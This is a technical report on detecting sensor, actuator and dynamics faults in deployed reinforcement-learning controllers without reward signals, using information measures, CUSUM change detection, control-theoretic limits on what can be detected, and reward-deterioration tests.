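# Runtime monitoring of deployed learning agents without reward signals

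## What the monitor sees and what it has to detect

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, or agent, by trial and error. The agent receives observations, takes actions and collects a numerical reward. Training adjusts its policy, the rule for choosing an action from an observation, to increase the total reward. Engineers usually fix the policy after training and then deploy the agent. Runtime monitoring means checking during operation whether the training conditions still hold. The monitor is a separate program that takes in data from the running system and raises an alarm when the data depart from normal operation.

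Agents of this kind now control industrial plants. The Japanese process control supplier Yokogawa (2025) announced that several of its reinforcement-learning agents were running the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator, then connected them to the plant's existing control system to keep that system's safety functions in place. In initial results, the unit used 10% to 15% less steam and 10% to 15% less amine, the solvent that absorbs the acid gas. These are the company's own figures from an ongoing evaluation, and Yokogawa does not say whether the agents continue to learn in operation. If a sensor drifts or a valve stops responding to commands, a fixed policy still issues actions.

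### One machine, step by step

HalfCheetah is a simulated running robot used as a standard test problem. The Farama Foundation's documentation page, *Half Cheetah*, describes the robot as a flat, two-dimensional body of nine parts whose task is to run to the right as fast as it can. At each step the agent receives 17 readings. Eight are positions: the height of the body's front tip, its tilt, and the angles of six leg joints. Nine are velocities: the forward and vertical speed of the front tip, its rate of rotation, and the rates at which the six joints turn. The agent responds with six numbers between −1 and 1, which set the torques at the thigh, shin and foot of the back and front legs. The simulator applies these torques for 0.05 seconds and returns the next 17 readings. An episode runs for 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds of simulated time.

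Each step of this loop gives a record (s, a, s') of the observation, the commanded action and the next observation. For HalfCheetah, a record contains 17 + 6 + 17 = 40 numbers. The s' of one step becomes the s of the next. The interaction stream is the sequence of records.

Such a stream differs from the inputs of an image classifier, for example, which come from outside. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark for detecting abnormal conditions in reinforcement learning, that the agent's own actions help produce the observations it receives next. An unusual reading may therefore mean that something broke, or only that the robot has moved into an unusual posture.

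### Why the policy stays fixed

*Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) calls the usual practice of deploying a fixed policy "train-then-fix". Its examples include the backgammon program TD-Gammon, the Go program AlphaGo, and controllers for stratospheric balloons and for tokamaks, the magnetic vessels used in fusion research. According to the paper, the environments in these cases were stationary or easy to simulate, or the deployments were too brief or too local for significant drift to appear. The best-known successes of fixed policies are therefore weak evidence of how such policies perform in long deployments.

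Aviation regulators prefer systems that do not learn during operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed rules that would forbid such learning in certified systems. Developers would instead retrain a system offline, introduce the new version through a documented change process and monitor it in service for deviations, as the agency explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. The FAA, the United States regulator, likewise separates "learned" AI, which is static, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Developers can assure the safety of a learned system during design and validation, the agency says in a passage quoted by Urban Air Mobility News. The FAA worries that learning systems may adapt for the worse and become less safe than they were at the start, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

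Behdin and colleagues disagree with the practice for some agents. They argue that an agent should keep learning if a reward remains available in service and the world is too complex for training to cover. Their examples are Lyft's matching of drivers to riders and Cursor Tab, a code-completion system whose developers collect new data and deploy an update every 1.5 to 2 hours. Their argument does not cover agents that receive no reward in service, and the operators of those agents need another way to find out that conditions have changed.

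A fixed policy simplifies the monitor's task. In *The Informational Cost of Agency*, Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026) tested a monitor on 21 HalfCheetah agents. They froze all the policies first so that they could attribute deviations in the stream to the faults they introduced and not to continued learning.

### Three places where a fault can enter

A fault may lie in the sensors. Mittag and colleagues simulated such faults by altering recorded observations. They added random noise to every reading, set readings to zero, or delayed them by up to ten steps. In another test, they shuffled the values of some readings across time, which preserved each reading's usual range and removed only the relationships between readings.

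The fault may also lie in the actuators. In the stuck-actuator test of Mittag and colleagues, the machine intermittently repeats an earlier action whatever the policy commands. The robot trials in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) include commands rotated by 90°, 137° or 180°, so that the hand moves in the wrong direction, and a dead zone in which small commands produce no motion. The interaction stream normally records the commanded action, which may differ from the action the machine executed. If a thigh motor on HalfCheetah died, the stream would show an ordinary torque followed by leg motion that didn't match it, though either reading might look plausible alone.

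The third place is the dynamics, which determine how the body and its surroundings respond to an executed action. Hafez and colleagues raised gravity to 110% of its normal value and, in other trials, pushed the robot's torso with a force of 5 or 10 newtons. Real machines also change slowly, through wear and the seasons. Mittag and colleagues imitated a joint that stiffens or loses its lubricant by letting the dynamics drift over 200 steps. At the start of the drift, the data are almost indistinguishable from those of normal operation.

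This division is by cause, which the monitor cannot always identify from the stream. *OOD-RL-Bench* includes a fault that multiplies every change of state by a constant, to represent a change in mass, friction or actuator strength. These changes belong to different parts of the loop but may affect the stream in much the same way. A fault in one part of the loop can also affect other parts. For example, a noisy sensor leads the policy to choose different torques, which change the body's posture by the next reading.

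### Coupling and task performance

Coupling is the statistical dependence, in normal operation, between what the agent observes, what it does and what happens next. In HalfCheetah, for example, a given posture and set of torques regularly lead to a particular new posture 0.05 seconds later. A coupling monitor has to detect when this dependence weakens or changes.

A change in how commands, motion and sensor readings fit together is different from the agent doing its task badly. Hafez and colleagues describe moderate sensor noise for which the policy partly compensates, so the robot keeps running and its reward hardly changes, although the readings no longer fit the motion as they did. Behdin and colleagues list changing goals among the things that shift after deployment, for instance when priorities or regulations change. The agent then pursues the wrong aim, although the machine responds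 to every command exactly as before. Reward can also be low without any fault. Hafez and colleagues trained their agents with two standard algorithms, and in undisturbed running the agents from one collected roughly half as much reward as those from the other.

The distinction between disturbed coupling and task failure matters less when faults are severe. In the robot trials in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, only 12 of the 180 runs with a fault completed the task without intervention, so the two nearly coincided. Yet only 83 runs left the region that counted as safe, so more than half never became dangerous. An alarm about coupling is therefore best read as a sign that an assumption of the training no longer holds. Predicting task failure or danger to people requires further evidence. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned systems that act in the physical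 world, similarly concludes that no single monitoring signal proves task failure.

### What a monitor may read

Monitors differ in how much of the system is open to them, and a fair comparison has to keep this in view.

- **The interaction stream only.** The monitor receives copies of s, a and s'. The method of Hafez and colleagues works at this level, without the policy's weights, its internal signals or the reward. An operator can use such a monitor on an agent bought from a supplier who discloses nothing about its design.
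- **The stream and the reward.** The monitor also receives the score of each step, if anything in service still computes one.
- **The inside of the policy.** The monitor reads the internal activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of a neural network. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) takes this route for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

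The boundary between the first two levels is not always firm. HalfCheetah's reward is its forward speed minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques. Forward speed is one of the 17 readings and the torques are also in the stream, so anyone who knows the formula can closely approximate the reward from the stream. In this test problem, "without reward" is therefore a restriction the experimenter chooses. The restriction is real when the stream lacks the quantity that defines success, such as whether a parcel reached the right person.

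Monitors with the same access at run time can also differ in what their builders needed beforehand. A stream-only monitor may contain a large learned model of normal operation, and most monitors need recorded data that the builder believes is free of faults.

### From a score to an alarm

Most monitors reduce the data to a score, a single number for each step or window of steps. A higher score usually means the data look less like normal operation. The builder runs the agent without faults to get a baseline and uses it to choose a threshold. The monitor then raises an alarm the first time a score crosses that threshold. Hafez and colleagues computed the mean and standard deviation of their measures over 14 undisturbed episodes for each agent, and counted any later value more than three standard deviations above or below the mean as a detection. Mittag and colleagues set most of their thresholds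 at a high percentile of the scores from clean runs.

Suppose a monitor's scores in normal operation average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the builder sets the alarm at 16. An experimenter stages a fault in each of five runs. The score first crosses 16 after 4, 10, 12 and 30 windows in the first four runs, and never crosses it in the fifth.

The detection rate is the share of faults that raise an alarm after onset, here four in five, or 80%. Detection latency is the time from onset to the first alarm, and it averages 14 windows over the four detected faults. For a missed fault, Mittag and colleagues use the time from onset to the end of the run. If the fifth run ended 100 windows after onset, this rule raises the same monitor's average to 31, more than double. A latency figure therefore means little unless the reader knows how misses were counted.

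The false-alarm rate comes from runs in which nothing changed. If 3 of 1,000 fault-free windows score above 16, the rate is 0.3% per window. Hafez and colleagues computed a new value every 50 steps, which is every 2.5 seconds of HalfCheetah's time, or 1,440 times an hour. At that pace, a rate of 0.3% per window produces about four false alarms an hour. A detection rate without a false-alarm rate is close to uninformative, since a monitor that alarms constantly detects every fault. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more faults and take longer to detect others, and there are mathematical limits to how much any design can reduce this tradeoff.

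The AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty sample scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with 0.5 as chance. For example, if three faulty samples score 11, 14 and 17 and three normal samples score 9, 10 and 12, the faulty sample scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. But with the alarm threshold at 16, only one of the three faulty samples would trigger it. A high AUROC shows that the scores help distinguish faulty samples from normal ones, but an operator still has to find a suitable threshold.

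Someone or something also has to act on an alarm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and similar systems, recommends specifying the required response for each monitored condition, its deadline and the authority that confirms the event, because detection is useless once it is too late to intervene safely. In the robot trials, stopping the robot when the alarm went off reduced unsafe runs from 83 to 19 of 180, but it did not restore the task, and completed tasks went from 12 to 10.

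### Entropy and mutual information

Some monitors score coupling directly, with two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because its outcome is easier to guess, and a coin with two heads has none.

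Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y),

where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the pair taken together. Toss two fair coins, and suppose that a hidden mechanism can make the second match the first more often than chance.

| How often the second coin matches the first | Entropy of each coin | Entropy of the pair | Mutual information |
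|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no link) | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| 90% | 1 bit | 1.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Each coin looks fair on its own in all three rows, so the link is visible only when both coins are watched together. For an agent, the first coin corresponds to the observation and action together, (s, a), and the second to the next observation, s'. If the link weakens from its level in the third row to that in the second, checking the range of each reading separately finds nothing wrong, but the mutual information falls by almost half.

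Mutual information can also drop when nothing is wrong. It can never exceed the entropy of either variable, so a robot that stands almost still produces little of it even when every motor works. Bipredictability, the measure Hafez and colleagues propose, therefore divides the mutual information by the sum of the variables' separate entropies.

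## What mathematics says can and cannot be detected

A threshold on a single score ignores everything the monitor received before the current step. Since the 1950s, statisticians have studied rules that accumulate evidence over time, in a field called quickest change detection. In the basic problem, data points arrive one at a time, drawn from one probability distribution until an unknown moment, the onset, and from a different distribution afterwards. A good rule raises an alarm soon after the onset and seldom before it. For simple cases, the theory gives the shortest delay that any rule can achieve. Control theory also describes faults that no rule can detect.

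### A machine with one reading

A machine much simpler than HalfCheetah is enough to show both results. Let x be the position of a cart on a track, measured from the point where it should stay. At each step the controller commands a move u, and a random push w also shifts the cart:

x' = x + u + w.

The pushes w are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The controller commands a move halfway back to zero, u = −0.5x, so the next position is x' = 0.5x + w. The position's mean square V settles where V = 0.25V + 1, which gives V ≈ 1.33.

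The interaction stream consists of the records (x, u, x'). The residual is x' − (x + u), which equals the push w in normal operation. Figures for this cart without a named source are this report's own calculations.

### Page's cumulative sum

Suppose the actuator develops a constant offset and moves the cart one unit further to the right than commanded at every step. The residual now has a mean of 1 instead of 0, and its variance stays at 1.

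A monitor can raise an alarm whenever a single residual exceeds a limit. Early quality-control charts, such as Walter Shewhart's of 1931, judged each result this way. A limit of 3.72 produces one false alarm per 10,000 steps on average. After the onset, each residual has only a 0.33% chance of exceeding that limit, so the alarm takes about 300 steps.

The British statistician E. S. Page proposed a faster rule in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. It converts each residual r into a measure of evidence, the logarithm of how much more probable r is with the fault than without it:

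z = ln[f₁(r) / f₀(r)],

where f₀ is the distribution before the change and f₁ the distribution after it. For the offset of 1, this works out as z = r − 0.5. The rule adds up the evidence and never lets the sum fall below zero:

W = max(0, previous W + z).

The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. The reset to zero prevents a long period of normal operation from building up a large negative sum, which later evidence of a fault would first have to cancel. In the following example, the offset begins at step 4.

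| Step | Residual r | Evidence r − 0.5 | Sum W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.7 |

None of these residuals comes near 3.72, but once the offset is present, the sum climbs by 0.5 per step on average. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) calculates the rule's performance for exactly this shift. With a threshold of about 7.4, the rule raises one false alarm per 10,000 steps and detects the shift after 14.8 steps on average, about twenty times faster than the limit on single residuals.

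### Lorden's bound on the delay

The delay depends on how much the two distributions differ. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is the average of z over data that come from the faulty distribution:

D = E₁[ln(f₁(r) / f₀(r))].

D is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. It is zero if the fault does not change the distribution, and θ²/2 if the fault shifts the mean of a unit-variance normal variable by θ. For the actuator offset, D is therefore 0.5 nats per step, which matches the average increase in W in the table.

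Gary Lorden of Caltech related this quantity to the delay in 1971. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, describe his approach. Lorden considered all rules whose mean time to a false alarm is at least γ steps. He judged each rule by its average delay in the worst case, meaning the least favourable onset time and the least favourable data before it. For large γ, the smallest delay that any rule can achieve is approximately

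ln(γ) / D.

An alarm requires ln(γ) nats of evidence, and each step after the onset contributes D nats on average. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the formula to a 33-number signal taken from a language model and estimates D at 3.5 nats per token. At that rate, the shortest delay is 1.3 tokens if one false alarm per 100 tokens is acceptable.

The easier half of Lorden's proof shows that the CUSUM achieves the stated delay. The CUSUM is equivalent to starting a separate test at every step, each adding up evidence from its own starting point and stopping if it reaches ln(γ). In normal operation, each test has at most a 1/γ chance of ever stopping, and Lorden showed that the first stop among them therefore takes at least γ steps on average. After a change, the test that began at the onset needs about ln(γ)/D steps. The harder half of the proof shows that no other rule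 does better. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal in Lorden's sense for every γ, provided the samples are independent and both distributions are known.

The formula applies in the limit of very rare false alarms, and it overstates the delay at practical false alarm rates. The next table compares its predictions with the delays that Moustakides and colleagues computed at one false alarm per 10,000 steps.

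| Shift of the mean | Information per step (nats) | ln(10,000)/D | Computed CUSUM delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 18 steps | 14.8 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 74 steps | 48.6 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,842 steps | 605 steps |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 184,207 steps | 5,637 steps |

In the last row, the delay is more than half the average interval between false alarms, so an operator could hardly tell a true alarm from a false one. Since the CUSUM is optimal here, only a more informative signal or a greater tolerance for false alarms would shorten the delay.

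Where the signal is informative, making false alarms rarer adds little delay, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of γ. At HalfCheetah's 20 steps per second, one false alarm per 10,000 steps means one every eight minutes or so. Reducing that to one per week, or about 12 million steps, raises the formula's delay for the actuator offset from 18 steps to 33, which is still under two seconds.

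The waiting time for a false alarm is roughly exponential, according to *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, so its mean is enough to describe the distribution. If the mean is 10,000 steps, the chance of a false alarm within a single 1,000-step episode is about 9.5%.

Lorden's criterion also assumes that the fault occurs at the worst possible time. If the fault instead comes after a long period with many false alarms, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is optimal. The difference in practice is small. For a shift of 0.1 in that setting, Moustakides and colleagues report an average delay of 516 steps for Shiryaev–Roberts and 531 for the CUSUM.

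### A weakened actuator

A loss of actuator strength is harder to detect than an offset, which pushes the cart in the same direction at every step. If the gain falls to 0.6, the actuator carries out 60% of each commanded move. The cart then follows x' = x − 0.3x + w = 0.7x + w, and its mean squared position rises from 1.33 to 1.96.

This is a change in what statisticians call a first-order autoregressive process, in which each value is a fixed fraction of the last plus noise. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, derive the information for such changes. If the fraction changes from λ to λ′ and the process stays centred on zero,

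D = (λ′ − λ)² / (2(1 − λ′²)).

With λ = 0.5 and λ′ = 0.7, this gives 0.039 nats per step. At one false alarm per 10,000 steps, Lorden's formula gives a delay of 235 steps, thirteen times the delay for the offset. The true delay is probably about half as long, since a standard approximation that treats the sum of evidence as a continuous random walk gives roughly 120 steps.

The fault supplies so little information because the controller usually commands small moves, and losing 40% of a small move is hard to distinguish from the random pushes. With the fault, the residual is 0.2x + w. Its mean is still zero, so a CUSUM that looks for a shift in the mean is unsuitable. Its variance rises only from 1 to 1.08, and a monitor that scores the size of each residual separately captures about 1/27 of the information in the stream. Most of the evidence is in the relation between the residual and the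 command. When the controller commands a move to the left, the cart tends to end up too far to the right.

A fault can also improve performance. If the gain rises to 1.4, the cart follows x' = 0.3x + w and stays closer to its target, with a mean squared position of 1.10. The information falls to 0.022 nats per step, and Lorden's formula gives 419 steps. If the constant offset of 1 is also present, the two faults together yield 0.28 nats per step, little more than half of what the offset yields alone, because the stronger correction partly counteracts the offset. Polunchenko and Raghavan found more generally that when both the drift and the fraction change, some intermediate value of the new fraction makes the change hardest to detect.

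### Faults that feedback compensates

Under the controller u = −0.5x, the constant offset moves the cart's average position to 2, where the controller's command of −1 cancels the offset. Engineers often remove such standing errors with an integral controller, which also responds to the accumulated past error. One example is u = −0.5x − 0.1S, where S is the sum of all earlier positions. After the offset begins, the average position rises to 1.65 within three steps, falls to 0.23 by the tenth, and stays within 0.1 of zero from the twelfth. S settles at an average of 10, so the −0.1S term supplies a permanent command of −1.

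The mean and spread of the tracking error have both returned to normal. A monitor of position alone has only about a dozen steps in which to detect the fault, as does a test on episode returns if the reward depends only on position. But the residual, x' − (x + u), still has a mean of 1. It provides 0.5 nats of information per step while the fault lasts, and the CUSUM detects the fault in about 18 steps by Lorden's formula, or 15 by exact calculation. Feedback has removed the fault's effect on measured performance, but not its effect on the relation between command and motion. The fault may still matter because the actuator now uses part of its range to cancel the offset and has less left for a large disturbance.

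With a faulty sensor, the result can be the reverse. Suppose the position sensor begins to read too high by a constant b, so that the agent receives y = x + b. Adding b to both sides of the equation of motion gives

y' = y + u + w.

This is the equation of the healthy cart. The controller drives the reading to zero as before, but the true position settles around −b instead of 0. Every record after the onset has the distribution it would have had without the fault, so D is exactly zero, and no monitor of the stream can detect the offset from those records, however much data it collects.

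The offset's only trace is a single jump in the reading when it begins. For b = 1, the jump contributes 0.5 nats of evidence, but an alarm set to allow one false alarm per 10,000 steps needs about 9.2 nats. The jump would have to be about 4.3 times the standard deviation of the random pushes to provide that much. If the same offset builds up gradually over 100 steps, the total evidence is only 0.005 nats.

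The offset cannot be detected at all because this cart has no natural resting place, so it moves the same way everywhere on the track. If a weak spring pulled it towards the true zero point, so that x' = 0.9x + u + w, the sensor offset of 1 would leave a mean of 0.1 in the residual, and the CUSUM would need about 605 steps to detect it. A second, independent measurement of position would expose the fault much sooner, but only if the stream included it.

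### Undetectable faults in control theory

Control theorists have worked out when such blind spots exist. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) studies linear systems in which unknown signals disturb the internal state, the sensors or both. These signals can represent component failures or an attacker who knows the whole system. A disturbance is undetectable if the measurements it produces could also have come from normal operation with a different starting state. The cart's sensor offset meets this definition, because a faulty cart at position x gives the same readings as a healthy one at x + b.

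The paper distinguishes static monitors, which check each set of measurements separately, from monitors that also use a model of how measurements follow one another. Static monitors cannot detect any disturbance that acts only on the dynamics. Monitors that use the dynamics miss only disturbances that satisfy the system's equations without changing the output. Such motions are known as zero dynamics. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) likewise describes attacks built on zero dynamics as perfectly stealthy against detectors that examine output residuals. Pasqualetti and colleagues used the theory to design an undetectable attack that steals water from a reservoir in a model of a municipal network.

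Their conditions imply that a disturbance of the dynamics is always detectable if the monitor receives every state variable from working sensors. This guarantee does not cover agents that receive only some of the variables or whose sensors may fail.

These results assume a deterministic model. Random noise does not make an undetectable disturbance detectable, and it can hide further disturbances that resemble it. However, the definitions allow for a worst case in which a disturbance's effects cancel exactly at every sensor. Accidental faults, such as a worn bearing, need not produce this cancellation, but the cart shows that at least one ordinary fault, a constant sensor error, can be undetectable without anyone designing it to be.

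### Detecting a fault without knowing its cause

The cart also shows why the stream does not always identify the cause of a change. Return to the controller u = −0.5x and consider two different faults. In one, the actuator's gain falls to 0.6. In the other, the actuator is sound but the track has tilted away from the target on both sides, so that the cart's own motion carries it outward and the coefficient of x rises from 1 to 1.2:

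- **Weak actuator:** x' = x + 0.6(−0.5x) + w = 0.7x + w.
- **Changed dynamics:** x' = 1.2x − 0.5x + w = 0.7x + w.

Position, command and next position have the same joint distribution under both faults. The divergence between the faults is therefore zero, and no quantity calculated from the stream can separate them. Each fault diverges from normal operation by 0.039 nats per step, so a monitor detects them equally fast. Hafez and colleagues propose to locate faults using the components of their information measure, and this limit applies to that proposal too.

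This is a problem of closed-loop identifiability, the question of whether data recorded under feedback determine the machine's properties. Because the command here is always −0.5 times the position, the data determine only the coefficient of x minus half the gain. Infinitely many pairs of coefficient and gain give the same value, 0.7.

Pasqualetti and colleagues proved a general relation between detecting faults and attributing them to channels, where a channel is a state variable or a sensor. Some fault on k channels is impossible to attribute if and only if some fault on at most 2k channels is impossible to detect. This is because when two different faults produce the same output, their difference produces no output, and that difference can involve the channels of both. Reliably attributing a fault to a single channel therefore requires that no pair of channels can fail undetectably. A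 cautious check has to examine every set of 2k channels, which for a system with 35 channels means 595 sets for single faults and 52,360 for double faults.

Extra movement can resolve the ambiguity on the cart. The controller adds a small random move e, with a standard deviation of 0.5, to each command and records it. The weak actuator carries out 0.6e and the sound one carries out all of e, so the two explanations now differ by 0.02 nats per step. The monitor needs roughly 230 steps to tell them apart at an error rate of about 1%. In normal operation, the added movement raises the mean squared position by 25% for as long as it continues.

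Pasqualetti and colleagues also proved that test signals of this kind give no advantage against the worst additive disturbances, even if the attacker does not know the signal. The two results are compatible because probing helps detect faults that alter the response to commands. A weak actuator responds to the test move in proportion to its strength, so the move reveals the weakness. A constant sensor offset is the same whatever the controller does, and the cart's equation for y stays unchanged when e is part of the command, so probing does not help detect the invisible sensor error.

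Learned policies may provide some of this variety by themselves, because they are usually nonlinear and the command is not a fixed multiple of the reading. If the cart's commands cannot exceed 1 in either direction, a position of 3 leads on average to 2.4 with the weak actuator and to 2.6 with the changed dynamics. Only positions beyond 2 distinguish the causes, and the cart seldom goes there, so an operator cannot rely on ordinary operation for a diagnosis.

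### Where learned agents depart from the theory

The delays above assume that both distributions are known exactly, but for a deployed agent the distribution after a fault is normally unknown. A CUSUM designed for a shift of +1 takes about 140 steps to find a shift of +0.4, twice as long as one designed for +0.4, and will practically never find a shift of −1. The CUSUM detector in Mittag and colleagues' benchmark does not require a fault distribution. It subtracts the normal mean and a fixed allowance from the monitored quantity, then adds up the results. Shifts smaller than the allowance do not accumulate, so setting it still means choosing the smallest shift to detect.

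A more flexible rule computes the sum for every fault in a specified family and uses the largest. Lorden showed that, for a broad class of distributions, this rule reaches the same leading delay, ln(γ)/D, whichever fault in the family occurs. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) instead designs the CUSUM for the least favourable pair of distributions within stated limits. The resulting delay is within a bounded factor of that of a rule designed for the true distributions. Both methods need a list or range of possible faults, which an engineer can only guess for failures nobody anticipated.

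Samples from a feedback loop are also dependent, but this alone does not invalidate the theory. Polunchenko and Raghavan explain that the CUSUM still attains the leading delay for autoregressive processes with known parameters. However, a monitor that treats dependent data as independent can raise too many false alarms. Successive positions of the healthy cart have a correlation of 0.5, so the variance of the average over a long window is three times what the formula for independent data gives. A limit that should produce false alarms in 0.27% of windows then produces them in about 8%. Polunchenko and Raghavan cite several studies in which standard charts led to seriously misleading conclusions for this reason. Residuals from an exact model avoid the problem because they contain only the independent noise.

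Monitors of learned agents rarely have an exact model. If the monitor's model of the cart has a constant error that makes the residual average 0.3 in normal operation, the CUSUM that should raise one false alarm per 10,000 steps raises one about every 320 steps. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but lengthen the detection delays. Errors that vary with the machine's posture also make the residuals dependent again.

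*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) builds the uncertainty into the model by learning a range for each transition probability instead of a single value. The monitor estimates the risk that a safety violation, such as a landing aircraft coming too close to a vehicle on the runway, will occur within a set number of steps. It does not detect changes as such. It uses the observations so far to calculate the risk under every model within the ranges, and reports the highest. If the true system lies within the ranges, the reported risk is never lower than an ideal monitor would report from the same observations. Skurka and colleagues also show that the ranges become more precise as the developer collects more simulation runs. However, the ranges describe the system as it behaved in those runs. A broken sensor or actuator may move the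 real system outside them, and the guarantee then no longer holds.

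## Monitoring reward and what it misses

If a deployed system still computes a reward, the simplest monitor compares recent reward with a baseline from normal operation, usually using the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode. Suppose a HalfCheetah agent's returns average 4,000 with a standard deviation of 400, and a fault lowers the average to 3,600. A limit three standard deviations below the baseline is 2,800, and only 2.3% of faulty episodes fall below it. The average of 25 episodes has a standard deviation of only 80, so the three-deviation limit for that average is 3,760. The average of 25 faulty episodes falls below this limit 97.7% of the time, but 25 episodes take 21 minutes to run.

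A sequential test is faster. The fault lowers the return by one standard deviation. A CUSUM designed for a shift of that size detects it after 14.8 episodes on average, or about 12 minutes, at a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 episodes. This calculation assumes that returns are independent and normally distributed. Independence is plausible when every episode starts fresh.

Both methods wait for episodes to end. In *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and Mannor (2020) argue that operators often need to detect a change within tens of episodes, and a critical failure in less than one. They therefore designed a test that can be applied to the individual rewards of an agent with a fixed policy.

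### Weighting the steps of an episode

Individual rewards violate the assumptions of the standard tests. Greenberg and Mannor recorded 10,000 episodes of a HalfCheetah agent and averaged the rewards over blocks of 25 steps. The blocks remained correlated across hundreds of steps, probably because a robot that loses its stride needs time to recover. The strength of the correlation and the variance both changed throughout the episode, and the variance was highest in the later parts. In Pendulum, a test problem in which the agent holds a pole upright, the variance was up to 100,000 times as high at some steps as at others.

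Greenberg and Mannor treat the whole episode as one observation with many components. They assume that episodes are independent of each other and come from the same distribution, but make no such assumption about the steps within an episode. Recorded reference episodes supply the mean reward at each step and the covariance matrix C, which contains the variance of each step and the covariance of each pair of steps. The test then computes a weighted sum of the rewards X,

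s = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ, with w = C⁻¹**1**,

where **1** is a column of ones. It declares a deterioration if s falls below a threshold.

A two-step episode shows the effect of the weights. Suppose the two rewards are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and a fault lowers each by 1. The plain sum falls by 2, but its standard deviation is about 10, so this is a fall of only 0.2 standard deviations. The formula gives the steps weights of 1 and 0.01, and the weighted sum falls by 1.0 standard deviation. The average over episodes falls by three of its own standard deviations after about 227 episodes with the plain sum and about 9 with the weighted sum.

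Correlation changes the weights further. If the two rewards have a correlation of 0.5, the noisy step receives a small negative weight. Its value helps predict the noise in the first step, and subtracting that prediction increases the fall to 1.1 standard deviations.

Greenberg and Mannor proved that if the rewards are jointly normal and the fault lowers the reward at every step by the same amount, no test with the same false-alarm rate has a higher detection rate than a weighted sum of the rewards. Without normality, the weighted sum is still at least as powerful as the plain mean when there are many episodes. Its advantage over the mean grows as the variances become more unequal, and disappears if all steps are independent with equal variance.

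A fault may also lower the reward in only part of an episode. For this case, Greenberg and Mannor multiply the deviations from the mean by C⁻¹, discard the highest 10% of the results and sum the rest. A third, mixed test runs this partial test alongside the plain mean and Hotelling's test, a standard test for a change in the mean of several variables at once.

### Controlling false alarms with a bootstrap

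A monitor that tests repeatedly has many opportunities to raise a false alarm. In HalfCheetah, Greenberg and Mannor tested 40 times per episode, each time on both a 5-episode and a 50-episode window, which makes 4,000 tests in 50 episodes. If each test had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one false alarm would be practically certain. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests is safe but too strict, because overlapping tests tend to raise false alarms together. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) shows the same problem in comparisons of robot policies. A test designed for a single batch of trials exceeded its permitted error rate when applied repeatedly as results came in, while methods designed for sequential use stayed within theirs.

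Greenberg and Mannor set the alarm limit by bootstrap simulation. They draw whole episodes at random from the reference set, which preserves the dependence between steps within each episode, and join them into an artificial fault-free run. They apply every test to this run and record the smallest p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme in normal operation). After many repetitions, they set the limit so that 5% of the artificial runs would have raised an alarm.

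The method worked in the simulators. On new fault-free runs, the false-alarm rates were close to the intended 5% per 50 episodes in HalfCheetah and per 30 episodes in the other two test problems. If false alarms occur at a constant rate, HalfCheetah would average one in about 13.5 hours of running. The 10,000 reference episodes amount to almost six days of the robot's time, but 300 episodes, or just over four hours, were enough to set the limit reliably.

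The guarantee depends on later normal episodes resembling the reference episodes. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) gives an extreme example of a broken assumption, in models that keep adapting in use and monitor themselves. Two detectors with a formal guarantee on the mean time to a false alarm both raised an alarm in all 405 fault-free runs, at each of three thresholds between 1,000 and 100,000. A fixed policy removes adaptation as a cause, but a change of season or workload could still make a machine's normal episodes differ from its reference set.

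### Results in three simulators

Greenberg and Mannor trained agents for Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, a simulated person who has to walk without falling. They then changed the simulators and ran each sequential test 100 times per scenario. Some scenarios raised the control cost, the part of the reward that penalises effort. Others changed gravity, mass or the length of a pole or leg, or added noise to the actions.

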